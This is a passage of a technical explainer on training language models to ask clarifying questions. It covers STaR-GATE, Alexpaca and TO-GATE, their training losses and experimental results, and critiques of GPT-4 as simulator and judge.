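A scorer that changes during training can also work. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, scored questions with the model they were training, reasoning that a good question should reduce that model's uncertainty. The trained model raised agents' success rate on simulated customer-service tasks by 3.7% compared with no clarification.

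A drawback of the fixed scorer is that it can only reward information the original model can use. If Mistral 7B can't work out what a subtle reply implies for the answer, the question that prompted the reply gets no credit.

### One round of training

In the first round, the Questioner is the original model. It has ten conversations with the Roleplayer about each of the 12,500 pairs in group A, or 125,000 conversations in total. Each conversation has up to three turns, and each turn is a question and a reply. The researchers spread the lengths about evenly so that the model doesn't get used to just one. Because they set the length, the Questioner never has to judge when it has enough information.

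The original model then scores all the conversations, and the researchers keep the best one for each pair. This is a fairly strong filter, because the best of ten random conversations has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being in the top tenth of those the model would produce for that pair.

Next, the Questioner that took part in the winning conversation reads it again and writes its most likely answer to the request. The researchers add this answer to the end of the conversation and fine-tune the original model on the result. For a conversation with questions *q₁*, *q₂* and so on, replies *h₁*, *h₂* and so on, and final answer *r*, fine-tuning minimises

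$$L = -\sum_k \log p_Q(q_k \mid t, q_1, h_1, \ldots, q_{k-1}, h_{k-1}) - \log p_Q(r \mid t, s^*)$$

where *s\** is the winning conversation. The user's replies appear only to the right of the bars, as something the model reads. The researchers mask them, which means that the model gets no training in writing them. Without the mask, the Questioner would also learn to imitate users and might start answering its own questions. Some of the models that Li, Wu and Meng trained did this for other reasons, writing a question and then a plausible reply without waiting for the simulated user.

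The fine-tuned model becomes the Questioner for the second round, which uses the requests and personas in group B. The third and last round returns to group A. The researchers alternate so that a model never produces training conversations about requests or personas it has already trained on.

Two groups are enough for any number of rounds because fine-tuning always restarts from the original model. The Questioner used with group A in the third round has been fine-tuned only on conversations about group B. Group A has influenced it only indirectly, through the earlier model that produced those conversations.

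### Keeping the ability to answer

A model trained only on questions may forget how to answer. Andukuri and colleagues show this with a version they trained without the final answers. When Zara asks about her job interview, the model asks about her background and the role. She replies that she is an astrophysicist and wants to emphasise her research experience. When the researchers then ask for its final answer, it responds with more questions, including how she plans to highlight that experience.

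To prevent this, they add a penalty to the objective that keeps the new model's answers close to those of the previous round's model. They call this response regularization. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim Q_{\eta-1}}\left[\log p_{Q_{\eta-1}}(r \mid t, s) - \log p_{Q_\eta}(r \mid t, s)\right]$$

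*Q*<sub>η−1</sub> is the previous round's model and *Q*<sub>η</sub> the new one. The average is over answers *r* that the previous model would write. Only the last term depends on the new model, so reducing the penalty means making the previous model's answers more likely under the new one. Fine-tuning on those answers does this, so the researchers add one to each winning conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning in the same terms, with the training examples as samples from the distribution that the model should match. STaR-GATE uses only the most likely answer to each conversation, so it approximates the average in the formula.

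The penalty applies only to answers, so the Questioner can change how it asks questions. But no step in the loop checks whether the added answer is good or uses what the user said. The Questioner learns to keep answering as it did before, but with a more informative conversation to draw on.

Training on the gold responses at this step teaches the model to invent details about its users. GPT-4 wrote those responses with full knowledge of the persona, so they contain facts that may never have come up in the conversation. For example, the training answer might mention sailing when Zara hasn't. Andukuri and colleagues tried this version too, and the model did invent such details.

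*Retaining by Doing* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning makes models forget skills, suggests that it helps to train on fresh answers from the latest model. Models that trained only on text from their initial version forgot a great deal. They forgot less when they trained on text that the latest model generated at the start of each pass through the data. STaR-GATE also renews its answers every round, but Andukuri and colleagues didn't test whether their Questioner had become worse at other tasks.

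### What changes from STaR

Like STaR, STaR-GATE is a form of expert iteration, but its reward is graded instead of all-or-nothing. Even if all ten conversations help, the researchers can pick the one that helps most.

However, STaR-GATE sets no minimum for its graded reward, so it keeps the best of ten conversations even when all ten are poor. STaR, by contrast, keeps nothing when every attempt at a problem fails. Suppose the gold response in the pasta example had a log-probability of −280 before the Questioner asked anything. All three conversations would then have made it less likely, perhaps because the replies went off topic, but the researchers would still train on the one that scored −285. They calculate the score without a conversation when they test the model but don't use it as a threshold in training. Requiring the best conversation to beat that score would be a simple safeguard.

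STaR-GATE also has no hint step like STaR's rationalization. The nearest equivalent would be to show the Questioner the persona and have it write a question that brings out the important facts. Such questions might rely on details from the persona. For example, after reading about Zara's childhood, the model could ask whether she has a hobby involving boats, which it would have no reason to ask if it knew only her name. STaR-GATE also needs hints less than STaR does, because every pair provides a training example.

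Another difficulty is that each conversation gets a single score. If a winning conversation contains a useless question followed by a good one, fine-tuning makes both more likely. STaR likewise reinforces faulty steps in a correct solution. CIGAsk scores each question separately, by comparing the log-probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply to that question. When Li, Wu and Meng removed this part of the reward from their 7-billion-parameter model, its score on the cases where it had asked for clarification fell from 0.768 to 0.700. The same change reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's score to nearly zero.

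A vague question can also win if the Roleplayer volunteers information. In one printed conversation, the Questioner asks Zara about her experience and the role she wants, and she brings up sailing without being asked about hobbies. This probably raises the score, since her gold response mentions sailing. Deng and colleagues found that when a simulated user is too helpful, the model tends to earn high rewards with generic questions. They therefore trained with a stricter simulated user, which reveals facts about the task only when a question is specific and relevant. STaR-GATE limits the length of the Roleplayer's replies but not what it may volunteer.

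### An earlier attempt with an answer key

A year before STaR-GATE, a student project at Stanford applied STaR to asking questions, using problems whose answers could still be checked against an answer key. Kulkarni's *Ambiguity Resolution in Conversational Question Answering through Minimal Question Identification* used small deduction puzzles. A puzzle might state that Jessica is a mouse and that mice are afraid of cats, and then ask what Jessica is afraid of. Kulkarni removed up to two of the necessary facts from each puzzle. GPT-J, the model from the original STaR experiments, could ask for the missing facts, and GPT-2, a smaller model with access to all the facts, answered its questions.

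If GPT-J reached the correct one-word answer, Kulkarni kept the whole dialogue and fine-tuned the model on it. As in STaR, he gave the model hints for some of the unsolved puzzles. Each hint was one correct question and its answer. Accuracy on 500 test puzzles rose from 17% to 83% without hints and to 92% with them.

Part of this improvement came from learning the format of the task. With four example dialogues in its prompt, the untrained model already solved 56% of the puzzles, compared with 94% for the fully trained model with the same prompt. The puzzles are also very alike, so the test puzzles closely resemble the training puzzles.

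The simulated user caused some of the remaining errors. When GPT-J asked about the common phobias of mice, GPT-2 replied that mice are afraid of sheep, although the missing fact was that they are afraid of cats. GPT-2 had trained only on questions in a fixed format and sometimes answered other questions incorrectly. Kulkarni also tried the trained model on a few ambiguous puzzles about people's heights. It asked no more questions than the untrained model, and both confidently gave wrong answers.

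## STaR-GATE: what the experiments found

Andukuri and colleagues tested their method in 2024 on the 500 test pairs, made from 50 requests and 10 personas not used in training. As in training, Mistral 7B was the Questioner and Mixtral 8x7B was the Roleplayer. GPT-4 was both the Oracle and the judge. Current models are far stronger, so the comparisons between versions of the method are more useful than the exact figures.

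STaR-GATE reports two measures. The first is the log-probability of the gold responses given the conversation, which tests the model's questions and the replies they bring out. The second is the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers, which tests the whole system, including the final answer.

### What the conversations reveal

The original Mistral model scored each gold response under four conditions:

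| What the scorer reads before the gold response | What the condition is for |
|---|---|
| The request alone | Shows how likely the response is with no information about the user |
| The request and the persona | Shows how likely it is with full information |
| The request and the Questioner's conversation with this user | Main test |
| The request and the Questioner's conversation with a different user | Separates facts about this user from the general effect of a conversation |

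The Questioner had ten conversations about each pair, so each average in the last two conditions covers 5,000 conversations. In the main test, the log-probability of the gold responses rose with every round of training. It also rose, but stayed much lower, when the Questioner talked to a different user from the one the gold response was written for. For example, the answer GPT-4 wrote for Zara, the astrophysicist, became more likely with training even when the conversation was with someone like June, who owns a bistro.

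Andukuri and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personas. June cooks and loves music, and so does another persona, a semi-retired criminal profiler named Reece, so what June says is partly true of him.

The form of the gold responses is probably a second reason. They all address someone personally and mention their work or hobbies. After any conversation about a person's life, the scorer should assign a higher probability to that kind of answer than to a plain list of tips. If training makes the Questioner ask more about people's lives, this effect will grow from round to round, whoever answers its questions.

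So only the difference between the right user and the wrong one is evidence that the Questioner's questions drew out information about this user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Zara's gold response has a log-probability of −300 with no conversation, −285 after a conversation with June and −260 after one with Zara. Of the total gain of 40, 15 would come from having a conversation with anyone and 25 from having it with Zara. Even the 25 could be too high, because June's replies are misleading as well as irrelevant. A conversation about a bistro may make an astrophysicist's answer less probable than a neutral conversation would.

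The error bars on these scores are small because there are so many conversations. But all the conversations involve the same ten invented people, so the scores are a less certain guide to how the Questioner would do with new people.

### The 72% win rate

For the second measure, the trained model and the original model each questioned the user and then answered the request. GPT-4 read the persona, the request and both answers, but not the conversations. It compared the answers in up to 100 words and chose the one that better suited the user's background and preferences.

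After two rounds of training, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers 72% of the time. The largest gain came in the first round, and a third round brought no further improvement. Each win rate is based on about 300 comparisons, so the 72% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because a quirk of one persona affects about 30 comparisons at once. Reporting the best of three rounds may also slightly overstate the method's benefit.

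The prompt in this test required the original model to ask questions too, so the 72% measures what training adds to a model that is already asking them. The researchers report no win rate against a model that answers immediately, so we don't know how much the whole exchange helps the user.

In one of the paper's examples, a user named Zara wants to prepare for a job interview. The original model asks about the industry, the role and the company culture. It then gives ten tips, most of which would suit any applicant, such as dressing professionally. The trained model asks about her background, her strengths and weaknesses, and what appeals to her about the employer. Zara replies that she sometimes struggles to express her thoughts in a non-technical way, and the model's first suggestion is to practise explaining complex concepts simply.

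This advice is better, provided Zara really has that problem. Her persona describes her as reticent but doesn't mention trouble with technical language, which the Roleplayer seems to have made up when asked for a weakness. The judge can't tell where the advice came from. A real applicant would know her own weaknesses, so the same question might work better with a person.

The trained model also has some odd habits. In another printed conversation, it writes that it is about to give an open-ended question that could reveal more about the user's background, then asks the question. The researchers call this a form of chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A user would probably find it strange, but the score doesn't penalize it.

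Dou and Liu (*TO-GATE*, 2026) later repeated the experiment as a baseline for their own method. Their STaR-GATE model won 73.83% of comparisons, close to the original result. It won 77.76% when they used Gemma 7B, a small Google model, as the Questioner instead of Mistral. They trained for four rounds and also reported the best round.

Their judge, again GPT-4, compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order. The Mistral-based model won 82.00% of the time when its answer came first and 65.67% when it came second. This 16-point difference came from the order alone, which is a reason to trust the judge less. Andukuri and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias should mostly cancel out in their 72%.

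### Changing one part at a time

The researchers also ran several variations of the method to test how much the result depends on each part. All win rates below are against the original model.

| Variation | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72% after two rounds |
| Training on questions only, without answers | Falls over the rounds |
| Training on the gold responses instead of the model's own answers | Falls at first, then settles at 50% |
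| Mistral 7B as the simulated user in the test | 65% after two rounds |
| Gemma 7B as the simulated user in the test | 62% after one round |
| Llama 3 8B as Questioner and Roleplayer, GPT-4 as Oracle | 66% after one round |
| Llama 3 8B as Questioner, Roleplayer and Oracle | 65% after one round |

The version trained only on questions loses the ability to answer, so its win rate falls. But its questions still improve, since the log-probability of the gold responses rises over the rounds almost as much as with the full method.

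Zara's answer from the version trained on the gold responses includes advice to prepare a well-crafted CV and cover letter, since she is a writer, and a suggestion that she rehearse with her pet python, Nimbus. Neither the writing nor the python appears in her persona or the conversation. They may come from other people's personas, because this version was trained on thousands of answers full of other people's jobs and pets. GPT-4 had access to the persona, so it could detect such inventions, and this version ended up no better than the original model.

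This version's conversations still scored slightly higher than the full method's. The researchers had expected higher scores because the model learns to write the gold responses directly. But the original model does the scoring, so the score should depend only on the conversation. A more likely explanation is that a model trained on gold responses learns what they tend to contain and asks about it. In the python example, it asks Zara what she enjoys doing in her free time, and she tells it about sailing, which her gold response mentions.

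Andukuri and colleagues switched to other Roleplayers only after training. The win rate dropped from 72% to 65% with Mistral 7B and to 62% with Gemma 7B. With about 300 comparisons each, the drop to 65% is on the border of what chance could produce. The researchers suggest that the two smaller models may be worse at playing a person. The Questioner may also have adapted to Mixtral's way of replying, and this test doesn't separate the two explanations. The researchers recommend training with several Roleplayers, and later work has examined the effects of changing the simulator more closely.

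The test with Llama 3 8B in all three roles examined whether the method needs a much stronger model to write the targets. Andukuri and colleagues added it in the paper's August version, after only suggesting in the first version, from March 2024, that a stronger Questioner might act as its own Oracle. Replacing GPT-4 with Llama as the Oracle changed the win rate from 66% to 65%, well within the margin of error. The true difference could still be several points in either direction, and the researchers ran just one round and call the test exploratory.

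The Oracle doesn't have to be more capable than the Questioner because it is given the user's persona, and a model can write a personalised answer fairly easily with that information.

### Better questions or better answers

The most informative variation tested the trained model's questions separately from its answers. The original model answered the requests after reading the trained model's conversations, and GPT-4 compared these answers with the ones the original model gave after its own conversations. Because the same model wrote both sets of answers, any difference between them had to come from the questions and the replies to them.

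The trained model's conversations won 57% of comparisons after two rounds and 50% after three. The available results fit in a small table:

| | Original model answers | Trained model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model asks | 50% by definition | Not reported |
| Trained model asks | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three | 72% after two rounds |

We can use these figures to estimate how much of the improvement came from the questions. The usual model of paired comparisons, called Bradley–Terry, gives every competitor a strength and sets the odds of one beating another equal to the ratio of their strengths. This means that successive improvements multiply the odds. A win rate of 72% corresponds to odds of 0.72/0.28 = 2.57, and 57% to odds of 0.57/0.43 = 1.33. Then

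$$2.57 \approx 1.33 \times 1.94$$

Replacing the original model's conversations with the trained model's multiplies the odds of winning by 1.33, and replacing the original model's answers as well multiplies them by a further 1.94. If both models answered from the trained model's conversations, we'd therefore expect the trained model to win about 66% of the time, which is equivalent to odds of 1.94.

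On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up, better questions account for about 30% of the improvement after two rounds. With only 300 comparisons, though, the 57% could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, which would put the questions' share between about 5% and 55%. After three rounds, the estimated share is zero. Most of the measured improvement therefore seems to come from how the trained model answers, although the method is meant to teach it to ask better questions.

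Andukuri and colleagues give the questions more credit. They argue that the original model never learned to use a conversation when answering, so it ignores much of the information that the better questions draw out. If they are right, the questions and answers improve the result together, and the 30% measures only how much the questions help a model that makes poor use of the replies.

The table doesn't show how often the trained model would win if it answered from the original model's conversations, which would help to settle this. If it still won about 72% of the time, the new questions would add almost nothing. If it won barely more than half, its better answers would depend on the better questions. Another test could give the trained model a conversation with a different user from the one it was answering. If it still did well, it would have learned a more appealing way of writing, regardless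 of what the user had said.

The improvement in the answers is puzzling, because the researchers included answers in the training data only to keep the model answering as it did before. The likely cause is the way they selected conversations. In the first round's training data, each of the original model's answers follows the best of ten conversations, so these answers should contain more personal detail than its usual ones. Training on 12,500 of them may teach the model to give such answers even after an ordinary conversation.

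The two measures also conflict. When the original model reads the trained model's conversations, it assigns the gold responses a higher probability, but its own answers hardly improve. This can happen because scoring a response is easier than writing one. To score a gold response that compares interview nerves to sailing, the original model only has to assign "sailing" a reasonable probability given the words before it, whereas to write the response, it would have to produce the comparison itself.

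By the third round, the log-probability is still rising, but the original model gets no benefit from the conversations. Dou and Liu similarly found in their own experiments that question scores kept rising after the second round, while the quality of the answers didn't rise steadily. They also found cases where STaR-GATE asked good questions and then answered badly. A rising log-probability is therefore weak evidence that users are getting better answers.

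In a later study, the improvement depended much more clearly on asking. Pranav M R and colleagues used a simulated user to train a model to recover details missing from a description. When it asked a fixed number of questions, the trained model recovered 50.6 percentage points more of the missing details than the untrained one. When it wasn't allowed to ask, most of this advantage disappeared. Their test doesn't separate good questions from good use of the replies, because a model that can't ask has no replies to use. But it rules out that the model had only become better at writing descriptions, and STaR-GATE has no equivalent test.

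### GPT-4 as author and judge

In the main experiment, GPT-4 wrote the personas and the gold responses, and also judged the final answers. Any quirks in how GPT-4 writes and judges personalized answers could affect both what the Questioner learns and how well it appears to do.

The prompts make this more likely. The researchers told GPT-4 to describe each person's likes, dislikes and social life, among other things, and then to tailor the gold responses to people's hobbies, interests and relationships. They told the Questioner to ask about background, interests and social life, and they asked the judge which answer was more aligned with the user's background and preferences. They didn't ask in any of the prompts which answer would do most to help Zara get the job.

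A judge model may favour models trained on its own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged the two copies trained on their answers, each judge's win rate for its own copy was on average 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' win rates for that copy. There was almost no such bias between GPT-4o and Llama.

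Any favouritism towards GPT-4's text probably explains little of STaR-GATE's result. The main version trains on the Questioner's own text and uses GPT-4's answers only to choose between conversations. The version trained on GPT-4's text should have benefited most from favouritism, but it won only half its comparisons. Llama also worked about as well as GPT-4 as the Oracle.

More seriously, a language model may be a poor judge of what a particular person wants. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, name STaR-GATE among the studies that rely on such judges, often without adequate validation. They gave GPT-4 profiles of real people and asked which of two options each person would prefer, then compared its choices with the people's own answers. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

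That average includes an easy dataset, on which GPT-4 scored 94.6% because one of the options plainly reflected the profile. On the other three it scored between 59% and 73%. Often the profile didn't contain the relevant fact. Dong and colleagues point out that you can't infer much about what someone likes to drink from knowing they are a doctor. Zara's message in a bottle is similarly little help in judging interview advice.

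Random mistakes by the judge, however, pull every win rate towards 50%, so they wouldn't inflate STaR-GATE's. If a judge makes the right choice 72.5% of the time, even a model whose answers were always better would win just 72.5% of comparisons. A model that hadn't improved could reach a 72% win rate only if the judge's mistakes consistently favoured one kind of answer.

Later studies suggest that judges do make mistakes of this kind. *APM* (2026) found that an open model, gpt-oss-120b, gave higher scores to answers that sounded personalised, even when they contained no information about the user. Giving the judge a persona, as STaR-GATE did, reduced this effect but didn't remove it. In the interview example, the trained model's answer uses Zara's name and promises "personalized suggestions", which is the sort of wording that could raise its score.

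People seem harder to please than language-model judges. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated 54.6% of personalised answers no better than generic ones. Every language-model judge in the study gave higher ratings than the people did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.37. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked four language models to predict whether researchers would be satisfied with parts of personalised reports. The models did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

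Other evidence supports such judges. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine annotators made 419 judgements comparing pairs of personalised answers, and a language model agreed with the majority in 90.14% of cases. But these annotators were computer science graduate students reading someone else's profile, and outsiders can agree with a model and still misjudge the user. When Dong and colleagues had people predict survey answers from strangers' profiles, the majority answer of three annotators was right 63.3% of the time, about the same as GPT-4 on the same cases (62.3%).

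The 72% result is good evidence that training made the answers fit the personas better, as judged by GPT-4. It is much weaker evidence that the people described would have preferred those answers, and weaker still that the answers were more useful.

### What went untested

No person took part in the study as a user, author or judge of the answers. Andukuri and colleagues don't list this as a limitation. The preprint version of the replication, *TO-GATE* (2025), acknowledges that finding out real people's preferences could be "slightly different" from the simulation. The difference may be larger than that, because the Roleplayer always replies, has a detailed life story to draw on, and follows instructions to help the assistant towards a perfect answer.

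The first limitation the researchers discuss is the need for gold responses, which they say prevents them from calling the method full self-improvement. They suggest judging the questions directly as well as by their effect on the gold response. They also note that repeated rounds take a lot of computation when most of the benefit comes from the first one, and they propose trying other training methods, such as reinforcement learning that updates the model directly from the scores. They didn't vary the amount of training data, which they expect to matter a lot, or test the model on other kinds of task.

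The conversations also had at most three questions, and about a third of them ended after the first, so the model benefits from asking as much as possible in that question. The trained model's first message to Zara asks about her professional background, industry, strengths, weaknesses and what appeals to her about the employer. The Roleplayer can answer all of this in a few sentences, but a person typing on a phone might answer one part and ignore the rest.

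## Alexpaca and TO-GATE: missing facts, and learning from failed conversations

Questions about taste, like those in STaR-GATE, are hard to judge because nobody can say for certain what the best interview advice for Zara would be. A question is easier to judge when it asks for a fact that the researchers themselves removed. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) built a test on this idea in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, and used it to train a model called Alexpaca, named after the quiz-show host Alex Trebek.

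### Asking for a deleted fact

The test uses HotpotQA, a collection of trivia questions that each require several facts from Wikipedia. One asks when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. The answer takes two facts: the composer is Terry Riley, and Riley was born on 24 June 1935. Toles and colleagues delete one of the necessary facts at random, in this case the date of birth. Three models then work on the question:

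1. The Questioner reads the trivia question and the remaining facts, and writes one clarifying question, ideally "When was Terry Riley born?"
2. The answering agent, which plays the user, picks the sentence most likely to answer it from a list. The list contains the deleted fact, the facts the Questioner has already seen and about 39 sentences on similar topics, such as one about an Austrian composer born in 1925.
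3. The third model reads the chosen sentence with the other facts and answers the trivia question.

Flan-T5-Base, a small open model, fills the second and third roles. The researchers wanted a small model to give the final answer because a large one may have learned the answer in training. Deleting a fact lowered GPT-4o's score on the final answers by only 9.2 points, compared with 22.0 for a larger version of Flan-T5, apparently because GPT-4o has memorised much of Wikipedia.

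The score for an answer, *R*, is its word overlap with the correct one. The researchers then calculate how much of the loss the clarifying question recovered:

$$\rho = 100 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{reply}} - R_{\text{incomplete}}}{R_{\text{complete}} - R_{\text{incomplete}}}$$

On the 400 test questions, the answers scored 71.7 with every fact present and 53.0 with a fact missing. When a person wrote the clarifying questions, the answers scored 68.8, recovering 15.8 of the 18.7 lost points, or about 84%.

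To train Alexpaca, Toles and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, write clarifying questions for trivia questions made incomplete by deleting a fact. They kept a clarifying question if the answering agent replied with the deleted fact. If it didn't, Llama tried again, up to 40 times, with more randomness each time. They then fine-tuned the original Llama on 500 examples. The filter is the same as STaR's, with the deleted fact as the correct answer, but they ran the loop of generating, filtering and fine-tuning only once.

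| Who writes the question | Recovery, full set (7,404) | Recovery, test set (400) | Deleted fact returned, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater (dummy) | 22.5% | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 26.9% | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| Alexpaca | 37.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 46.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4 | 46.5% | 45.0% | 40.5% |
| Human | not tested | 84.4% | 68.5% |

The GPT-4 figures come from the preprint, *Alexpaca* (Toles, Huang and colleagues, 2023); the published paper reports GPT-4o instead. The abstract gives Alexpaca's improvement over Llama as 27.6%, but the results show an increase from 26.9% to 37.2%, which is 10.3 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms.

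The Repeater baseline just repeats the trivia question. It recovers over a fifth of the loss, probably because the answering agent tends to pick sentences that share words with the question. Untrained Llama barely beats Repeater on the full set and does much worse on the test set. Part of every model's score may therefore come from this tendency in the simulated user, so a model's lead over Repeater is a better measure of its skill. On the full set, training increased that lead from 4.4 points to 14.7.

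The human score comes from just one of the researchers, who knew how the test worked, so other people might do worse. But GPT-4 recovered only about half as much, and some of its mistakes were basic. One of its questions was "Who was president during the Nixon administration?" When the task was to find the birth year of the king who made the 1925 Birthday Honours, it asked who the king was, although the text it was given named George V.

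Alexpaca's questions recovered the deleted fact more often than GPT-4's did (189 times against 162 on the test set), but they improved the final answer slightly less often (72 times against 79). The filter checks for one particular sentence, and others may contain the same information. When GPT-4o was the answering agent, it returned the deleted sentence much less often than Flan-T5 did, yet the final answers were about as good. Toles and colleagues also tried keeping the questions that improved the final answer, but this didn't significantly raise recovery, perhaps because the signal was too noisy. Only about 28% of the examples had any sentence on the list that could improve the answer.

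### What changes when the answer is a fact

When a fact has been deleted, the filter can reject every attempt at the problem, as in STaR but not STaR-GATE. The answering agent has to choose a real sentence, so it may give an irrelevant reply, but it can't invent one, as the Roleplayer did when it gave Zara a weakness. The final answer is short enough to check without a model judge.

The drawback is that someone has to know which fact is missing. Toles and colleagues know because they deleted it, but real requests don't come with a list of omitted facts. When the answer depends on the user's tastes, there may be more than one missing fact. A good pasta recipe could depend on the user's diet, kitchen and patience, so several questions might be equally useful.

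Another problem with asking for facts is that the user may not know them. People can usually say what they want, but few can say exactly how much they earned last year. Toles and colleagues point out that "Did you earn more than $X?" is easier to answer and may be all the assistant needs. Their answering agent always has access to the fact, so training on its replies can't teach a model to choose the easier question.

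A missing fact can also matter more than an unknown preference. Their example is a user who asks how to clean up a chemical spill. Water can make an alkali metal explode, and sweeping up a fine powder can put toxins in the air, so the assistant needs to know which chemical it is. Alexpaca hasn't been tried on such a case, though. In its test, exactly one fact is always missing, and the model always asks one question.

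### Learning from the worst conversation

Alexpaca and STaR-GATE both discard failed conversations. In *TO-GATE* (preprint June 2025, conference proceedings March 2026), Dou and Liu argue that this wastes useful information. STaR-GATE trains only on the conversation that makes the gold response most likely, so no step teaches the model to avoid bad ones. They say this leads the model to ask irrelevant questions. They also say the conversation sometimes misleads the model when it writes its final answer.

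There is some truth to this. Fine-tuning on the best conversation makes its questions more likely, and other questions become less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to one. A poor question that resembles a good one may even become more likely. In the pasta example, STaR-GATE would train only on the question about foods the user avoids, which scored −285, while Dou and Liu would also use the one about cooking time, which scored −310.

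Their method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a simpler form of preference training. The usual approach first trains a reward model on pairs of replies, then uses reinforcement learning to increase the reward while keeping the model close to a fixed reference model. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs.

The derivation, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out, starts from the model that reinforcement learning would ideally produce:

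$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta} r(x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* a reply and *r* its reward. The ideal model, π\*, takes the reference model's probability for each reply and increases it if the reward is high. The number β controls how closely the model stays to the reference, and *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

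$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward is now written in terms of the model's own probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that one reply beats another depends on the difference between their rewards. *Z(x)* is the same for both replies, so it cancels. If *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred reply and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

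$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. In words, the loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

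As an invented example, suppose training raises the log-probability of the better questions by 5 and lowers that of the worse ones by 15. With β at 0.1, the value Dou and Liu use, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the model's implied chance of preferring the better questions rises from 50% to 88%. The loss depends only on the gap of 20, so it would be just as low if the log-probability of the better questions fell by 5 and that of the worse ones by 25. Training on this loss alone could therefore make good questions rarer.

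### How TO-GATE builds its pairs

Each round of TO-GATE starts like a round of STaR-GATE, with ten conversations about each pair of request and persona. The untrained model scores them, and Dou and Liu keep the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations. The Questioner writes a final answer after each of these.

They first fine-tune the model on the questions and answer from the best conversation. The result becomes the reference model for DPO, which then trains on the contrast between best and worst. There is one loss for the questions, *L*<sub>c</sub>, and another for the final answers, *L*<sub>o</sub>:

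$$L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda} L_c + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} L_o$$

In the main experiments λ is 2, so the answers have twice the weight of the questions. The next round continues from the trained model, whereas STaR-GATE restarts from the original model.

A final answer counts as preferred if it followed the best conversation and as rejected if it followed the worst; no one ranks the answers themselves. If the model gives good advice after the worst conversation, DPO still makes that advice less likely. The worst of ten conversations is always a negative example, even if all ten went well or an odd reply from the simulated user caused the low score.

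### What the experiments found

Dou and Liu used Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B as Questioners, and the same models as STaR-GATE for the simulated user, the Oracle and the judge. They compared TO-GATE with STaR-GATE and with DPO without the fine-tuning step, training each for four rounds and reporting the best round. All win rates are against the untrained model.

| Questioner | Method | Win rate, trained model's answer first | Win rate, trained model's answer second | Average |
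|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | STaR-GATE | 82% | 66% | 73.83% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO alone | 74% | 49% | 61.33% |
| Mistral 7B | TO-GATE | 90% | 76% | 83.15% |
| Gemma 7B | STaR-GATE | 86% | 69% | 77.76% |
| Gemma 7B | DPO alone | 67% | 46% | 56.57% |
| Gemma 7B | TO-GATE | 86% | 77% | 81.50% |

The 9.32% improvement reported in the abstract is a difference of 9.32 percentage points between win rates of 83.15% and 73.83%, on Mistral only. On Gemma the difference is 3.74 points. If each win rate is based on about 300 pairs of answers, as the percentages suggest, the margin of error on such a difference is around five or six points. In that case, the Mistral result is probably real, but the Gemma result could be due to chance.

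The paper doesn't compare TO-GATE's answers directly with STaR-GATE's, but we can estimate the outcome with the Bradley–Terry model, as with STaR-GATE's results. On Mistral, the odds of beating the untrained model are 4.93 for TO-GATE and 2.82 for STaR-GATE. The ratio of these odds is 1.75, so TO-GATE should win about 64% of direct comparisons. On Gemma, it should win about 56%.

DPO alone did worse than STaR-GATE on both models, which Dou and Liu attribute to noise in the automatically generated conversations. Learning from bad conversations helped only when the model had first learned to imitate good ones, so it supplements STaR-GATE's method rather than replacing it.

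They also removed each part of TO-GATE in turn, using Mistral:

| Version | Average win rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full TO-GATE | 83.15% | |
| Without the part that optimises questions | 77.50% | −5.65 |
| Without the part that optimises final answers | 81.00% | −2.15 |

Dou and Liu conclude that the questions matter more. That is plausible, but the smaller drop is well within the margin of error and the larger one is borderline. Both parts also train the same weights, so training on questions may change how the model answers. Having the original model answer from the trained model's conversations, as STaR-GATE did, would have separated the two effects, but Dou and Liu don't report this test.

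The weighting made little difference. After one round, the win rate was 77.72% with λ at 1, 78.66% at 2, 77.20% at 3 and 75.61% at 6. In these four tests the trained model won more often when its answer came second, the reverse of the main results, so the column labels may be swapped.

### Judging in both orders

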